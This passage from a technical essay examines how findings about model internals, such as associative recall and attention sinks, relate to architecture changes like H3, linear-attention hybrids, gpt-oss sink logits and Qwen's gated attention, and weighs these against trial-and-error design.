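H3 meets the first two conditions, since the finding came first and the designers built the layer around it. Whether it meets the third is less clear. On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity. When each model kept two ordinary attention layers, the difference shrank to 0.2 and both beat the transformer. Gated State Spaces did this despite having scored barely above the 5% expected by chance on the induction test. The two attention layers supplied most of what Gated State Spaces lacked, and Fu and colleagues called their hybrid's success surprising.

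### A harder test of recall

By 2023, H3 and similar layers could solve the recall test and came close to transformers in perplexity. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data to find out what made up the remaining gap. They singled out tokens that a model could predict by recall, which they defined as the second token of any pair that had appeared earlier in the same text but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. If a text mentions Tim Rice twice, the second "Rice" is such a token.

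These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for an average of 82% of the gap. An attention model with 70 million weights predicted them better than a 1.4-billion-weight model built from Hyena, one of the rival layers.

The old test was too easy because it had only one question, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of thousands. Arora and colleagues wrote a test with several questions. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model has to give the right number for A, C, F, E and B in turn. Two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 numbers for texts of up to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and a third design needed longer vectors as the text grew, because they mix earlier tokens according to distance, in proportions fixed during training, whereas attention computes the proportions from each text.

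To check this explanation, they added three attention layers to a simple model without attention and let them act only on tokens that had occurred before. In a model with about 360 million weights, this lowered perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. When the layers acted on randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity rose to 12.94, although the random version had helped somewhat in a smaller model. Letting the three layers act on every token gave 8.59, so attention helps with more than exact repetition.

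This is strong evidence that recall matters, but it did not require looking inside a model. The 82% figure comes from token probabilities and a count of repeated pairs. Associative recall was an established test in machine learning long before anyone described induction heads. The study of internals added a reason to think that such an artificial test would predict performance on real text.

### Why a fixed-size state loses information

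Linear attention is the simplest layer with a fixed-size state, and its state is a matrix *S*. Each token adds the product of its value and its key:

*S* = **v**₁**k**₁ᵀ + **v**₂**k**₂ᵀ + … + **v**ₙ**k**ₙᵀ

The layer looks up the first value by multiplying *S* by **k**₁. Other stored pairs add noise to the result if their keys are not at right angles to **k**₁, much as they do in a feed-forward layer. With **k**₁ = (1, 0) and **k**₂ = (0, 1), the layer returns **v**₁ exactly. If a third token adds the key (0.6, 0.8) with value **v**₃, the same lookup returns **v**₁ + 0.6**v**₃.

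Zhong and colleagues estimate that, for random keys of *d* numbers, the noise after *n* tokens is about *n*/*d* times as strong as the signal. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the noise is as strong as the signal after about 128 tokens. The state has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers however long the text is, whereas ordinary attention keeps every key and value separately, which comes to 25.6 million numbers per head after 100,000 tokens.

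Linear attention only adds new values to its state, while newer layers also revise what the state holds. DeltaNet first reads out what the state already returns for a new key, then corrects it. Gated DeltaNet also lets old content fade.

Linear attention layers can recall much more than they usually do. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers directly on recall and found that they could retrieve about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state. At the state size of their language models, a single DeltaNet layer retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a text of 16,000 tokens.

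Yet their language models, with about 340 million weights, still recalled poorly after ordinary training. On rare repeated pairs, the four designs with a fixed-size state had a perplexity 13% to 25% higher than ordinary attention. On other tokens, the difference ranged from 2% lower to 4% higher. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their data depended on such recall, so ordinary training may do little to develop it. For the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the texts and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. This closed the gap at long distances but made general prediction slightly worse.

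The limit on a fixed-size state is real, but it does not explain the whole gap at this scale. An engineer who thought it did would change the architecture when changing the training might be enough.

### Hybrids that keep some full attention

Most designers have solved the problem by keeping a few full-attention layers. Kimi Linear, a 2025 model, has 20 linear-attention layers and seven full-attention layers, and Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every full one, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In Kimi Linear, only about a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the text.

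*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) provides the best controlled comparison. Its model has 7 billion weights and alternates three Gated DeltaNet layers with one attention layer. The model matched the score of Olmo 3, an otherwise closely comparable transformer, on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. The Gated DeltaNet layers replaced layers of Olmo 3 that attended only to recent tokens, so the comparison does not show the effect of replacing full attention.

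The recall studies explain why a designer should keep some attention, but they don't explain the hybrid's saving over the transformer, because both models can use full attention for recall. *Olmo Hybrid* offers a different explanation, with a proof that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how trained hybrid models divide work among their layers. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They cut the network off after each layer in turn, and accuracy stayed at chance until they included one particular full-attention layer, when it jumped to 67% of the way from chance to the full model's score.

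The linear layers were essential too. Removing the first linear layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in the four models tested. The researchers also copied the output of the three linear layers just before the full-attention layer from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the first prompt. The linear layers had therefore determined what to look up, and the full-attention layer retrieved it. This finding could help engineers decide which layers a hybrid model needs, but it came too late to influence the design of the models in the study.

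Arora and colleagues note that earlier work had shown hybrids to be effective without explaining why they needed attention. Lindqvist and Orvieto write that the recall gap has since motivated both hybrids and better ways of updating the state. The finding behind H3 has outlasted the layer itself. The recent hybrids described here use Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 or similar layers, but researchers still use the 2023 recall test.

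### Attention with nowhere to go

In many transformers, the first token receives a large share of the attention even when it means little. This is called an attention sink, and the softmax formula helps to explain it. If *s*ⱼ is the match between the current query and the key of token *j*, the weight on that token is

weightⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

A head's attention weights are always positive and add up to one, so it must attend to something. Suppose a head detects opening quotation marks and the text has none. If all four tokens in the text score 0, each gets 25% of the weight, and the head adds the average of four irrelevant values to the residual stream. If the first token scores 5 instead, it gets 98% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing as long as that token's value is close to zero. The first token works well for this because every later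 token can attend to it.

Xiao and colleagues described the effect in 2023 and used it to design StreamingLLM, a method for running models on very long texts. Software can save memory by discarding the keys and values of all but the most recent tokens, but the models they tested failed once the first tokens were gone. Also keeping the keys and values of the first four tokens restored normal performance without retraining.

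OpenAI used a similar idea in its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. Each head has an extra learned number, *b*, which adds exp(*b*) to the softmax denominator but has no value vector. If *b* is 5 and all four tokens score 0, the tokens together get only 2.6% of the weight, so the head can add almost nothing to the output without using a real token as a sink. OpenAI's model card cites the earlier research and gives this as the purpose. But it includes no comparison with a model trained without the change, so the third condition remains untested.

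### The Qwen team's gate

The Qwen team at Alibaba tested another change much more thoroughly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output of each attention head by a gate:

output′ = output × σ(*W***x**)

Here **x** is the current token's vector, *W* is a trained matrix and σ gives numbers between 0 and 1. A gate near zero reduces the head's output to almost nothing, even though the head's attention weights still add up to one. The researchers trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, varying the gate's position and form. The third column below gives each version's improvement in perplexity as a share of the largest improvement.

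| Gate | Perplexity | Share of best improvement | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | – | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in the output | 5.761 | 100% | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 88% | 7.3% |
| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 85% | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values, before mixing | 5.820 | 78% | 29.7% |
| Gate that cannot go below one half | 5.900 | 48% | 45.1% |
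| Gate that ignores the text | 5.917 | 41% | 36.4% |

The best gate nearly eliminated the sink. But a gate that could not go below one half left the sink almost unchanged and still gave about half the improvement, so removing the sink cannot be the whole reason the gate works. Qiu and colleagues point to a second cause. Without a gate, a head multiplies by its value matrix and then by its output matrix, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. A gate between them allows more complicated functions. Normalising each head's output at the same point, which adds almost no weights, lowered perplexity to 5.847 and gave about two-thirds of the best improvement.

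The extra weights do not explain the result. The best gate added 201 million weights, but adding the same number through more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Using one gate per head added just 1.6 million weights.

The gate mattered more in harder conditions. In a 48-layer model, training at a high learning rate broke down without the gate but proceeded normally with it. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the gated model scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ungated one 79.5. After the researchers extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suspect that ordinary models rely on attention sinks that adapt badly to the extension, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

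Qiu and colleagues did not start from the attention sink, although researchers had known of it for two years. They started with gates because other architectures already used them, tried more than 30 variants, and only then worked out why the best ones succeeded. A related gate may be a better example of a redesign that followed from measurement. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues added a gate to attention to remove extreme activations, which make a model hard to store at low precision, and found that attention also became less concentrated.

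The two case histories meet in Qwen3-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet with gated attention, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026).

### The case for trial and error

Many parts of the transformer became standard because they scored well, whether or not anyone knew why. In 2020, Noam Shazeer of Google tried several feed-forward layers that multiply two signals, and found that they worked better than the usual design. He offered no explanation in his paper, attributing the success to "divine benevolence". One of his variants, SwiGLU, has since become standard in open models.

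Most of the cases above arguably support this view. Fu and colleagues were surprised by their own hybrid, and the Qwen team chose its gate by comparing scores. StreamingLLM and the gpt-oss sinks are better examples of findings that led to designs, but StreamingLLM is a way of running existing models, and the gpt-oss sinks lack a published ablation. On this evidence, trial and error produced more of the lasting components. Research into how models work more often explained a success afterwards or gave designers a better test.

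Measuring how a model behaves can still be valuable to engineers. H3 appeared to match attention on the older recall test, and only a closer look at the errors showed that it didn't. An engineer who knows that a gate works partly by silencing heads can also judge which variants are worth trying next. Trial and error is practical for a small model, but nobody can train dozens of versions of a very large one.

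No study measures how much each of the two routes has contributed to recent progress, and both contributions may be small compared with the effect of more training. In the Qwen team's experiments, training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 400 billion lowered its perplexity from 7.50 to 6.18. Adding the gate to the longer-trained model lowered it only slightly further, to 6.13.

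Automated architecture search could strengthen the case for trial and error, since software can try far more variants than people can. In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google used a search that repeatedly altered transformer designs and kept the ones that learned best. Most of the gain came from two simple changes. One squared the output of the function *f* in the feed-forward layers. The other mixed each token's queries, keys and values with those of the two tokens before it. The second change gives a head direct information about the previous token, which an induction head otherwise has to get from a head in an earlier layer. The search found this change, which is useful for recall, a year before H3 and without any theory of recall.

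People still have to choose the score that a search optimizes. A search that used the 2022 recall test would have rated H3 as good as attention. If it had used overall perplexity, it would have given little weight to a failure on 6.4% of tokens, even though a user who asks about a name in a long document depends on those tokens.
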